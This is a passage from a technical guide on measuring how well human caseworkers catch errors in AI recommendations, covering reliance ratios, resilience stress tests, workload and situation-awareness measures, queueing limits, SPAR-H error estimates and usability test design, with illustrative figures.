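Langer, Baum and Schlicker also extend the theory to unfair outputs, but a test can score these only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 30% of disabled applicants and 15% of others. That is unfair if refusal rates should be equal, but perhaps not if the agency only requires the AI to be equally accurate for both groups. Langer and colleagues note in their paper on compliance testing that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A caseworker who sees one file at a time may also be unable to notice such a pattern, so the agency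 would have to show them a batch of files or summary figures to test them fairly.

### Judgements before and after advice

H and F don't show whether the AI misled a caseworker or the caseworker would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this an important ethical difference. They have people decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. This gives two ratios:

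Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Here are invented results for operator A, who ends up with the same 30 catches and 16 false rejections as before:

| First answer | AI's advice | Files | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
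|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 128 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A's RAIR is 16 ÷ 30, or 53%, and A's RSR is 27 ÷ 32, or 84%. Both ratios leave out files where the person's first answer matched the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

The table also shows that 14 of A's 16 false rejections came from sticking to a mistake that A had made alone, so training in the entitlement rules would probably help more than telling A to trust the AI. But the agency shouldn't use RSR in place of the catch rate, because RSR leaves out eight wrong recommendations on which A was wrong from the start. This makes A's RSR higher than the 75% catch rate, even though A missed five of those eight errors and they harm claimants as much as any others.

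People often score badly on RAIR. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people were wrong and the AI correctly disagreed, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time and switched the other 20%, so they were not much more likely to switch when they should have than when they shouldn't have. If the agency calculates d′ from disagreements alone, as Berger and colleagues do, it should not compare the result with a d′ calculated from all files. Operator A's d′, for example, is 1.96 across all files but about 1.09 on disagreements alone.

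Studies name and calculate these measures differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on what to measure. "Over-reliance" often means the share of wrong advice that people accept, which is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, for operator A. They also give a formula that counts only the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones and divides by all initial disagreements, which is 5 ÷ 62, or 8%, for A. A vendor who reports "8% over-reliance" should therefore have to show the fraction.

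*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up following the AI. A's switch fraction is 21 ÷ 62, or 34%. The 21 switches include 16 good changes of mind and five bad ones, and the measure counts both the same way, so it has the same weakness as the agreement rate.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real jobs people never decide without the AI. Caseworkers at the agency see the recommendation as soon as they open the file. If they had to commit to an answer first, they might resist wrong advice better than they do at work, as the pathologists who had a first assessment to defend may have done. The method is useful for diagnosing why someone makes errors, but the agency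 should base its pass or fail decision on how they perform under the normal procedure.

### Amounts instead of yes or no

Some operators set a number, such as a monthly payment. For them, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's advice − first estimate)

A caseworker first calculates €400, sees that the AI suggests €500, and settles on €475. The weight of advice is the €75 change divided by the €100 gap between the first estimate and the AI's suggestion, or 0.75. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts this fraction.

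The weight of advice measures how far the AI moved someone's answer, whether or not the answer became more accurate. If the correct payment is €490, the caseworker's error shrinks from €90 to €15. If it is €420, the error grows from €20 to €55, although the weight of advice is the same. The agency should compare errors before and after the advice, and report results for good and bad advice separately.

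### Liu's stress test

An operator who copes well with the AI's usual errors may still be in trouble when the AI gets worse, for example after a faulty update. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for this. The tester measures performance before a change in the AI's quality, makes the change, and tracks how performance develops:

p(t) = performance at time t ÷ performance before the change

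D (deepest loss) = 1 − lowest value of p

FR (functional resilience) = 1 − average shortfall of p below 1

Someone who never falls below their earlier level has an FR of 1. A short dip and a lasting collapse can have the same D, but the collapse has a lower FR.

Liu tried this on data from an earlier chess experiment with 100 people. In one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. The share of good final moves was .696 in trials 11 to 20, fell to .208 in the next five and recovered to .328 in the last five. The last two figures are .30 and .47 of the earlier level, so D is .70 and FR is .385. People's first moves, chosen before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop. This suggests that the advice caused the drop, since tiredness or harder positions should have affected the first moves too.

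The score of .208 is close to what participants would have scored by accepting everything from an AI that was right 20% of the time. They did adapt somewhat, but of the 48 people whose starting level was high enough to analyse individually, only about 8% got back to 90% of that level by the end. Participants had only ten trials to adapt. An operator with a week to notice the change might do much better, or might have sent hundreds of wrong letters by then.

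FR is hard to interpret because the starting level in the chess analysis already includes help from a good AI. Suppose someone would get .40 of the moves right alone and ignores the AI completely once its advice turns bad. Their FR would still be only .57. To judge the person fairly, the agency would also need their unaided score.

For single wrong recommendations, Liu uses three simpler figures: accuracy on the affected cases before advice (B⁻), accuracy on the same cases after advice (CP⁻), and the difference (Δ⁻). In yes-or-no decisions, CP⁻ equals the catch rate. Operator A's figures would be .80, .75 and −.05.

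| Study | People | Before wrong advice | After wrong advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 244 | .512 | .340 | −.172 |
| Dermatology | 223 | .510 | .439 | −.071 |
| Trip planning | 258 | .473 | .457 | −.016 |

The dermatology participants, who had an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field, lost less accuracy than the people who judged art. Their reliance ratios suggest that the reason was a general reluctance to change their answers rather than expertise. They kept a right answer against wrong advice 85% of the time but corrected a wrong answer after right advice only 10% of the time, compared with 67% and 31% for the art participants. The tasks were so different that this comparison can only be suggestive.

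In the art study, people who did better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −.42). Much of what looked like resilience may have been a general tendency to reject the AI's advice. Liu therefore recommends also reporting performance under good advice, so that people don't get credit for ignoring the AI.

The trip-planning study shows why the first answer matters. Final accuracy under wrong advice ranged from .209 to .721 across the six versions of the task, but most of that difference was already there before people saw any advice. More complex versions seemed to make people more vulnerable, but the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant after Liu adjusted for first answers (p = .119). An agency that looked only at final answers might have blamed the AI for errors its staff made because the files were hard.

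The fifth dataset comes from *Knowing About Knowing*, in which 249 people solved logic problems and some received a tutorial about their own performance. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the gap between estimated and actual performance shrank by about a third, from 1.67 to 1.14. Their accuracy when given wrong advice did not measurably improve. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to 6.0, so a modest benefit remains possible. A training provider therefore can't use better self-assessment alone as evidence that trainees catch more errors.

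These results all come from Liu's reanalysis of five existing datasets, covering 1,074 people in total. Liu had looked at the data while developing the method, so the formulas may fit these studies better than they would fit new ones. People in the art and dermatology studies each saw only five misleading cases, so one lucky answer moves an individual's score by 20 percentage points. Such scores are adequate for comparing groups of 200, but far too imprecise for deciding whether a particular caseworker is competent. No one has shown that a person who does well in one stress test will do well in the next. For now, the agency could use Liu's test to compare two screens or two training courses, but should wait for better evidence before using the scores to qualify individuals.

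### Why trust questionnaires don't measure appropriate reliance

Asking operators whether they trust the AI is much easier than planting errors in their work, but trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on what an operator does with each output. A caseworker who distrusts the AI may still accept its recommendations because 40 files are left and the day is nearly over, and one who trusts it may still reject a refusal that contradicts the bank statements.

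An operator whose trust in an AI matches its accuracy can still fail to catch its errors. A caseworker can correctly believe that the AI is right 95% of the time and still accept all six wrong recommendations every day.

Schemmer and colleagues measured reliance and trust in the same experiment. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI. That group corrected more of its mistakes after correct advice (RAIR of 38.9% against 29.6%), but kept its correct answers after wrong advice about as often as the other group (RSR of 69.5% against 71.9%). Average trust was also similar, at 4.40 out of 7 against 4.45, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance.

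The gain in RAIR was only just significant (p = .05), so it may not hold up. Even so, the questionnaire would have been the wrong instrument, because its four items, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", measure attitudes toward the AI rather than whether people catch its errors. Their reliability of .89 means only that they measure those attitudes consistently.

Trust scores can help explain a result. If a caseworker rejects 40% of correct recommendations and reports very low trust, the distrust may be the reason, and a supervisor can ask about it. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review collected subjective ratings alongside behavioural measures. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats a high rating as a pass.

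### Which measure suits which job

The choice depends mainly on when the operator sees the AI's output and what they can do with it.

| Job | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects recommendations that are on the screen from the start, like the caseworkers | Catch rate and false rejection rate for the pass mark; d′ and c to choose a remedy | Someone must establish which outputs are wrong |
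| Makes a judgement before seeing the AI's, like a radiologist who reads the scan first | RAIR and RSR, together with the catch rate | Each ratio uses only some of the cases |
| Sets an amount | Error before and after advice, with the weight of advice as an explanation | Good and bad advice need separate results |
| Depends on an AI whose quality may change | Liu's D and FR, with performance under good advice | The starting level may include the AI's help |
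| Watches for rare faults | Catch rate and number of false alarms per hour | Often too few false alarms for a stable d′ |
| Reviews long texts or an agent's work | Share of known faults found and number of unjustified objections | One output can contain several faults |

Reviewers of long texts are the hardest to score. Raees and Papangelis note that most of these measures come from tasks with one correct answer, which generated text often lacks. Suppose an AI drafts a decision letter with the wrong payment amount and an outdated address for appeals. A caseworker who sends it back because the tone is cold has rejected a wrong output but caught neither error. The agency should list the errors in each test letter beforehand and credit the caseworker only for those they identify. It should also check the corrected version, since a caseworker can spot a wrong amount and replace it with another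 wrong one.

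## Measuring workload, response time and the chance of human error

A competent operator can still fail if the job is too fast or too dull. Suppose a caseworker at the agency regularly catches five of every six wrong recommendations in a test with five minutes per file, but only two of every six on normal days with 120 files to clear. The caseworker knows just as much on a normal day, so another course would do little good. Unless the agency measures the conditions as well as the person, it can't tell whether a poor result calls for training or for fewer files. (All the agency's figures are again illustrative.)

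### Workload

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA describes as the gold standard for subjective ratings. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, with tasks ranging from simple mental exercises to aircraft simulation. They define workload as the burden on an operator of reaching a particular level of performance, so two people can have different workloads on the same task.

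After the task, the operator rates six scales, usually from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale, a high number means that the operator thinks they did badly. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. Here is how a caseworker might rate a day with 120 files:

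| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,085 |

The workload score is 1,085 ÷ 15, or about 72. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is only 55 because it counts physical demand as much as time pressure. NASA's manual explains that the weights account for people meaning different things by "workload", and that weighting made raters agree more closely in an earlier nine-scale version. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version gives more insight and places a reasonable burden on participants. The separate ratings are probably more useful to the agency than either total, because it can respond to high time pressure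 by assigning fewer files, and high frustration might mean the screen needs improving.

No score marks the point where overload begins. Hart and Staveland note that workload has no clear zero or upper limit, so comparing a caseworker's 72 with a published figure for pilots makes little sense. But people rank tasks fairly consistently, so the agency could have the same caseworkers rate a day with 67 files and a day with 120, and compare the ratings. It should collect ratings several times a day, since people remember recent work best and a rating at 5 p.m. may mostly reflect the last hour.

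A low workload score can also indicate a problem. According to Hart and Staveland, people who feel overloaded may drop parts of the task, respond hastily or settle for a lower standard. A caseworker who has stopped opening attachments may honestly report a low workload. The agency should therefore read workload scores alongside catch rates, and treat low values on both as a warning.

The questionnaire's development has gaps by current standards. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice, partly because the developers tested too few people per question. The score reflects how they built the scale, which may work better in practice than the score suggests.

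A secondary task measures spare attention during the work instead of afterwards. The caseworker might press a key whenever a tone sounds, and slower or missing responses suggest that the file is taking up more attention. But the tones also take attention away from the file, and some people will neglect the file to do well on the tones, so evaluators have to score both tasks.

Physiological measures such as heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance don't interrupt the operator, but they are hard to interpret. Pupils also respond to screen brightness and heart rate to coffee, and sweating can result from hard thinking or fear of the test. Each person also needs their own baseline. These measures are probably not worth the expense or intrusion in a benefits office, but they might be in a control room where operators can't stop to fill in a form.

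### Situation awareness

Someone who supervises a changing process can have a comfortable workload and still lose track of what is going on. Mica Endsley developed the best-known test for this, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), for pilots. The tester runs a simulation, freezes it at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. The score is the share of answers that match what was happening in the simulation.

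The questions cover what is there, what it means and what will happen next. For a caseworker who supervises an agent that sends decision letters, they might be:

- How many letters are waiting?
- Why has the agent paused?
- If you approve the next step, who will get a letter tonight?

The three kinds are best reported separately. A caseworker who gets 90% of the first kind right and 40% of the last can read the screen but doesn't know what their approval will do.

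In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed with air traffic controllers, operators answer questions while they work, with their screens on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The tester times how long a correct answer takes. An operator who has forgotten a number but knows exactly where to find it will still answer quickly, which is fair because real operators can look things up. The delay before accepting the question also gives a rough measure of workload.

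Critics of SAGAT argue that freezing the task disturbs it, and that questioning operators while their screens are blank tests memory more than awareness. Endsley responded with experiments in which operators performed about as well with freezes as without. These results make a large disturbance unlikely, but operators who expect questions may still pay attention to different things without performing better or worse. Live questions can also disturb the work. For example, asking "Which letters failed?" can prompt a caseworker to look for failed letters. Busy operators also put off answering, so the tester gets the least data from the busy periods that are of most interest.

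The dispute matters less to an organisation that checks for the effect in its own sessions. The agency could run a third of its sessions without questions and compare how often supervisors catch the agent's mistakes with and without them. It also shouldn't count every quick intervention as a sign of awareness. In research on remote ship monitoring that Saghafian and colleagues cite, skilled operators were better at holding back when intervention was unnecessary.

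### Sustained attention

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described goes back to experiments in the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. People watched a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and had to report its rare double steps. Psychologists call the fall in detection over a session the vigilance decrement, and it does not show up in an average over the whole session.

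The agency can look for something similar by splitting the day into quarters. One caseworker sees too few errors for this, but 50 caseworkers together see about 300 a day. Suppose they catch 88% of errors in the first quarter of the day, then 83%, 76% and 65%. The average is 78%, close to the agency's 80% gate, but claimants whose files come up last get much less protection.

A decline like this can have causes other than tiredness. Caseworkers may save difficult files for the end, or rush to finish their quota. If the decline remains after the agency shuffles the files, difficulty is not the cause. If the decline disappears on days with 67 files, the quota is a more likely explanation than the hours. The agency can also use false rejections to tell a drop in sensitivity from a shift in the criterion.

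In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) floats what he calls a wild idea for countering boredom in nuclear control rooms. A language model would give operators good and bad advice in random order, so they would have to stay alert. This might work, but the plant would need a reliable way to stop operators from acting on the bad advice.

### Response time

An operator has to stop a faulty system in time to prevent harm, so the tester has to compare the time available with the time the operator needs. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 has a clause on the "reaction timeframe". The available time starts when the fault starts, even if the alarm comes later. The time needed includes noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting and waiting for the system to respond.

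Suppose the agency's agent begins to write letters with the wrong payment amounts, and the print room collects them after ten minutes. Twenty caseworkers face this in a simulation, and it takes them the following number of minutes to stop the agent:

3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 12, 15

Two of the 20 caseworkers failed, taking 12 and 15 minutes, although the mean was 6.4 minutes, under the 10-minute limit. Response times are usually skewed this way because they can't fall below zero, but some people take very long. With only 20 caseworkers, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

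A tester can also hide the problem by accident. If the simulation stops after ten minutes and the tester records no time for the two caseworkers who were still working, the mean for the other 18 is a reassuring 5.6 minutes. Those two runs have to count as failures. A better criterion than the mean would be that 95% of caseworkers stop the agent within eight minutes, which leaves two minutes for delays such as a slow computer or a short break.

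Published response times need the same caution. People in automated vehicles often need 27 seconds before they can take over, so a designer who allows exactly that long may give many of them too little time. Johnsen and Park (2025) note that in a crisis in safety-critical work, people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. Sometimes the easiest remedy is to allow more time. If the agency had made the print room wait 20 minutes, all 20 caseworkers would have passed.

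### How many files fit in a day

Industrial engineers use a time study to measure how long a job takes. An observer splits the job into elements, times each one over many repetitions and adjusts for pace, since people often hurry when someone is timing them. If caseworkers average 4.5 minutes per file, but the observer judges that they are working 10% faster than a pace they could keep up all day, the normal time is 4.5 × 1.1, or about five minutes. The pace rating is the observer's opinion, so it helps to have two observers.

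The study should count only files on which the caseworker did every step in the task analysis. Timing ordinary work would include files on which the caseworker took shortcuts, so the agency might get an average of three minutes and conclude that 120 files fit comfortably into the day.

A caseworker who takes five minutes to check each file properly needs 600 minutes for 120 files, but the working day is only 420 minutes long. Caseworkers have to work unpaid hours, let a backlog build up or skip checks, and if they skip checks, the agency will record only that they closed 120 files. Even 84 files would fill the whole day, leaving no time for breaks or phone calls. Utilisation is the share of available time that the work takes up. At 80% utilisation, a caseworker has 336 minutes for files, enough for about 67. If 50 caseworkers now handle 6,000 files a day, the agency would need about 90 to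 check them all properly. With its present staff, it would have to cut the time for a proper check to 2.8 minutes.

The spare 20% is there because files and interruptions arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to work that people do with AI:

average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average time per case

Here ρ is utilisation and c² measures how much the time per case varies. If every case takes exactly the same time, c² is 0. For a caseworker who needs five minutes per file on average, the formula gives these waits:

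| Utilisation | Files a day | Wait if times vary little (c² = 0.5) | Wait if times vary a lot (c² = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59 | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 67 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 76 | 34 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 80 | 71 minutes | 143 minutes |

The figures assume that files arrive at random and that the queue has had time to settle, which may take more than a day at 95%. Above 80%, each extra file adds more to the wait than the last, though 80% is not a sharp threshold. An agency whose claimants can wait until the next day could go higher, while a hospital that reviews urgent scans should probably stay lower. At the agency's present level of 143%, the backlog grows every day, so the wait never stabilizes.

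### Queues and careless review

Congestion also changes how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute on one draft delays all the cases behind it, so a sensible reviewer checks only drafts that look risky enough:

risk below which a draft gets no check = cost of a reviewer's minute ÷ (effectiveness of checking × harm from a missed error)

As the queue grows, each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays more of the others, so the threshold rises. In one example, an increase in risky drafts makes the queue busier and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then lets through drafts that have almost a one in three chance of being wrong. This is a theoretical result with no data on real reviewers, and it assumes that they weigh these trade-offs rationally. But it could explain careless review without automation bias, and teaching people about that bias would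 not shorten the queue. A catch rate measured in a quiet week may also not apply when reviewers are busier.

The model also covers errors that create rework later. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person reviews a draft for half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes about 2.3 hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but task times vary far more. If doing the work by hand would keep the team busy half the time, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If it would keep them busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the time AI saves matters more when the team is nearly overwhelmed.

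A quick check can therefore take more staff time overall. Suppose a check of 2.8 minutes misses half of the AI's errors, while a five-minute check misses a fifth. With an error rate of 5%, the longer check catches 1.5 more errors per 100 files and takes 220 minutes more. If each missed error later takes the agency's staff more than about 147 minutes to sort out, the longer check saves staff time. The harm that missed errors do to claimants is a further reason to prefer it.

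*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would track measures such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour and time spent on each item. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. At the agency, the AI would stop sending files to a caseworker after the 67th. Managers may dislike the delays, but without a limit caseworkers would rush their checks and nobody would notice.

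### Learning curves

New caseworkers are slower, so the agency also has to know how long they need before they can take a full load. Industrial engineers often find that the time per case falls by a constant percentage each time a person's total experience doubles:

time for case n = time for the first case × n^(−b)

On a 90% learning curve, each doubling of the number of files completed cuts the time per file by 10%, and b is 0.152. A caseworker who needs ten minutes for the first file would need five after about 96 files. On a 95% curve, reaching five minutes would take roughly 11,700 files, or about 175 working days even at 67 files a day. Because the result is so sensitive to the learning rate, the agency should fit the curve to its own trainees instead of using a rate from another industry.

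Speed alone is a poor sign of competence. A trainee may get faster by learning where the relevant documents are or by learning which steps they can skip unnoticed. It would be safer to define time to competence as the time a trainee takes to meet both the time limit and the required catch rate, because one may improve faster than the other.

### SPAR-H step by step

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task under given conditions. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare to yield reliable statistics. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published one widely used method, SPAR-H, in 2005 and later added step-by-step guidance for its risk analysts. Boring and Blackman call SPAR-H easy to use, and its arithmetic is simple.

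Suppose the agency wants to estimate how often a new caseworker under pressure will accept a wrong refusal.

1. Define the failure. Here it is that the caseworker accepts a refusal that the file does not support.
2. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis means working out what is going on, and has a base error rate of 0.01, or 1 in 100. Action means carrying out a step, and has a base rate of 0.001. The caseworker has to recognise that the refusal is wrong and then reject it in the software, so both apply.
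3. Rate eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating comes with a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions.
4. Multiply the base rates by the multipliers.
5. Add the results for diagnosis and action.
6. Adjust the total if the failure could follow from an earlier one, such as a colleague's mistake on the same file.

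The multipliers for training and stress are:

| Condition | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and training | Low (under six months) | 10 | 3 |
| | Normal | 1 | 1 |
| | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| | High | 2 | 2 |
| | Normal | 1 | 1 |

For a caseworker with little experience and high stress, but otherwise normal conditions:

diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20

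action: 0.001 × 3 × 2 = 0.006

total: 0.206

The caseworker would miss about 21% of wrong refusals. Nearly all of that risk is in diagnosis, so making the reject button bigger would hardly help.

Time pressure makes things much worse. The agency allows 3.5 minutes for a five-minute check, which roughly fits SPAR-H's description of "barely adequate" time for diagnosis, with a multiplier of 10. The product would then be 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2, an impossible probability. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, the analyst therefore uses a correction, where M is the product of the multipliers:

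error rate = (base rate × M) ÷ [base rate × (M − 1) + 1]

With M = 200, this gives 2 ÷ 2.99, or 0.67. The rushed newcomer would fail to recognise two wrong refusals in three.

### How far to trust the number

An answer like 0.206 looks more precise than it is. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, notes that analysts lack validated models and data. The NRC has eased this shortage somewhat by collecting human error data from nuclear and other work in 27 tables. These data support a newer method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022). However, data on control rooms don't show how a caseworker responds to an AI that sounds confident.

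The method may transfer badly to AI review. For an experienced caseworker in normal conditions, SPAR-H gives an error rate of about 1%. In the mammography study, the very experienced readers got 54.5% of cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An analyst could rate the AI as a misleading interface, which multiplies the diagnosis error rate by 50, to 50%. This match is weak evidence for the method, because someone who knows the answer beforehand and can choose among eight conditions will nearly always find a match. The NRC also set that multiplier for problems such as faulty instruments, whose readings don't come with persuasive explanations as an AI's suggestions can.

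In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) describe where an analyst could fit AI into existing methods, including under interface, complexity, training and teamwork. They consider this feasible but limited, because nobody set the existing values with AI in mind. AI systems can also change, which makes an analysis out of date, and people may come to rely on them so gradually that no single error rate describes the operator. For jobs where people rarely act but may suddenly have to take control, they warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic.

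Bye is less worried, arguing that most modern methods start from what the human has to do and so still work whatever technology the human is using, and that AI may not introduce new kinds of failure compared with older automation. This is convincing for the list of tasks and conditions, which would look much the same for any system that gives advice, but less so for the probabilities. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts verify less and consider fewer explanations when they use highly accurate systems. If so, the chance of human error depends partly on how accurate the AI has recently been, which SPAR-H has no entry for.

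Multiplying the conditions also treats them as if they acted separately. The newcomer is probably stressed because there is too little time, so counting both stress and time pressure may count the same problem twice. Assuming that people err independently is another weak point, as it is for the two people who verify a biometric match, although SPAR-H offers a correction. Suppose a caseworker and a supervisor each miss 20% of errors. Under SPAR-H's formula for high dependence, the supervisor misses (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 60%, of the errors that the caseworker missed, so 12% get past both, compared with 4% if they erred independently. The analyst chooses the level of dependence, and that choice alone triples the result. According to *Comment on Research Information Letter Report* (Joshi, 2026), the NRC gave notice in November 2025 of separate guidance on dependence.

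The agency can more safely use SPAR-H to decide what to fix first. In the example, experience and training have a multiplier of 10 and stress has only 2, so it makes sense to look at training before stress. The agency can also record the predicted catch rate before it tests anyone, then compare it with the measured rate. If it predicts 79% and measures 40%, it should rely on the measured rate. The nuclear industry has compared predictions with results for its own methods, in an international study for the NRC and an American study by Forester, Liao and colleagues.

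### Attempts to adapt the methods to AI

Several people have tried to adapt these methods since 2025, mostly for nuclear plants and aviation. *Report 5*, an analysis of AI advice in nuclear operations, applies SPAR-H and two other methods to example scenarios and concludes that all three need changes. SPAR-H could take extra multipliers for the AI's reliability and for how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. But its treatment of dependence can't handle the operator's earlier actions, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response all at once. *Report 5* finds IDHEAS-ECA easier to extend because it already covers teamwork.

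On the same website, *Human Reliability Analysis* adds three failures to the usual list: following wrong advice, overriding right advice, and accepting invented information as fact. *PSA Integration* puts the first two into a tree with four branches, according to whether the AI is right and whether the operator follows it. This usefully corrects the SPAR-H example, which leaves out right recommendations that the caseworker rejects. If the caseworker misses 20.6% of the day's six errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the 114 right recommendations, the expected daily totals are 1.2 missed errors and 2.3 false rejections.

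The numbers in these analyses are placeholders. As of April 2026, *Human Reliability Analysis* reported no known data on how often people err when they work with language models in nuclear settings, and *Performance Shaping Factors* reports none for the proposed multipliers. *Report 5* attributes most of the uncertainty to AI reliability and automation bias. That is plausible, but because the inputs are invented, this result partly reflects the choice of inputs.

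In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri apply a newer method called Phoenix to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which faulty data from one sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. They estimate that, for the task of holding the control column, high stress and degraded attention raised the chance of incorrect operation from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They present this as a step towards analysing people who work with AI, but leave the AI's own failures to future work. The software also followed fixed rules, so the case provides little evidence about how people handle advice that is fluent, usually right and sometimes wrong.

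Other adaptations do not use probabilities. The 2025 edition of CRIOP, a SINTEF method for reviewing control rooms with checklists and scenarios, has an appendix on collaboration between people and AI. In SHERPA, an analyst goes through a task step by step and lists what could go wrong. Human Reliability, a consultancy, is extending SHERPA to cover the AI's actions as well as the human's. For an office like the agency, such a list is probably more useful at present than a calculated error rate, because the agency can use it to choose which failures to plant in a test and then measure the error rate in that test.

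## Running the operator test

Before the agency plants any failures in a test, it has to settle what the result will decide, because a test that can certify one caseworker is a poor way to choose between two screens. The work follows much the same order either way:

1. Choose participants who match the real workforce.
2. Give them the training that the real workforce will get.
3. Fix the version of the AI system and the interface.
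4. Build a set of cases with established answers.
5. Add seeded errors.
6. Record a baseline without the AI.
7. Run the test under working conditions.
8. Debrief the participants.
9. Decide by a rule that the agency wrote down before the first session.

The agency's figures are illustrative, as before.

### What 15 users can detect

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how manufacturers should test medical devices with users. Participants use the final version of the device to carry out every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30.

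FDA supports this number with a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average and 90% at worst. Samples of five found 86% on average and 55% at worst.

Rarer problems need more people. If a flaw trips up a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Share of users the flaw affects | Chance that 15 participants reveal it |
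|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

The FDA cautions that such formulas assume every user is equally likely to hit a problem, which isn't true of real users. It also treats the test as mainly qualitative. The purpose is to find which part of the interface caused an error, and the test is too small to measure how often the error happens. If two of 15 participants fail a task, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 40%.

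Manufacturers have tried to game numerical targets. Slides published by the US National Academies give the example of a target that 90% of minimally trained first-time users can program an infusion pump in under five minutes. Manufacturers claimed to beat such targets without explaining the risk from the failures they had observed. The agency needs a number because its gate is a catch rate, but it should also explain every serious miss, even when the overall rate is good.

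### Nuclear and defence practice

Nuclear plants test equipment, software, procedures and people together by putting whole crews through simulated emergencies, which the industry calls integrated system validation. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) lists what the NRC looks for in these tests. The people who run the test should have had no part in the design. The applicant should say whether each measure decides pass or fail or only helps to diagnose problems, and should give the basis for its threshold, which can be an engineering requirement, a benchmark system, a norm from many earlier systems or expert judgement. In the caseworker example, the agency's 80% gate is a requirement, because it follows from the harm the agency will tolerate. "At least as good as caseworkers without the AI" would be a benchmark.

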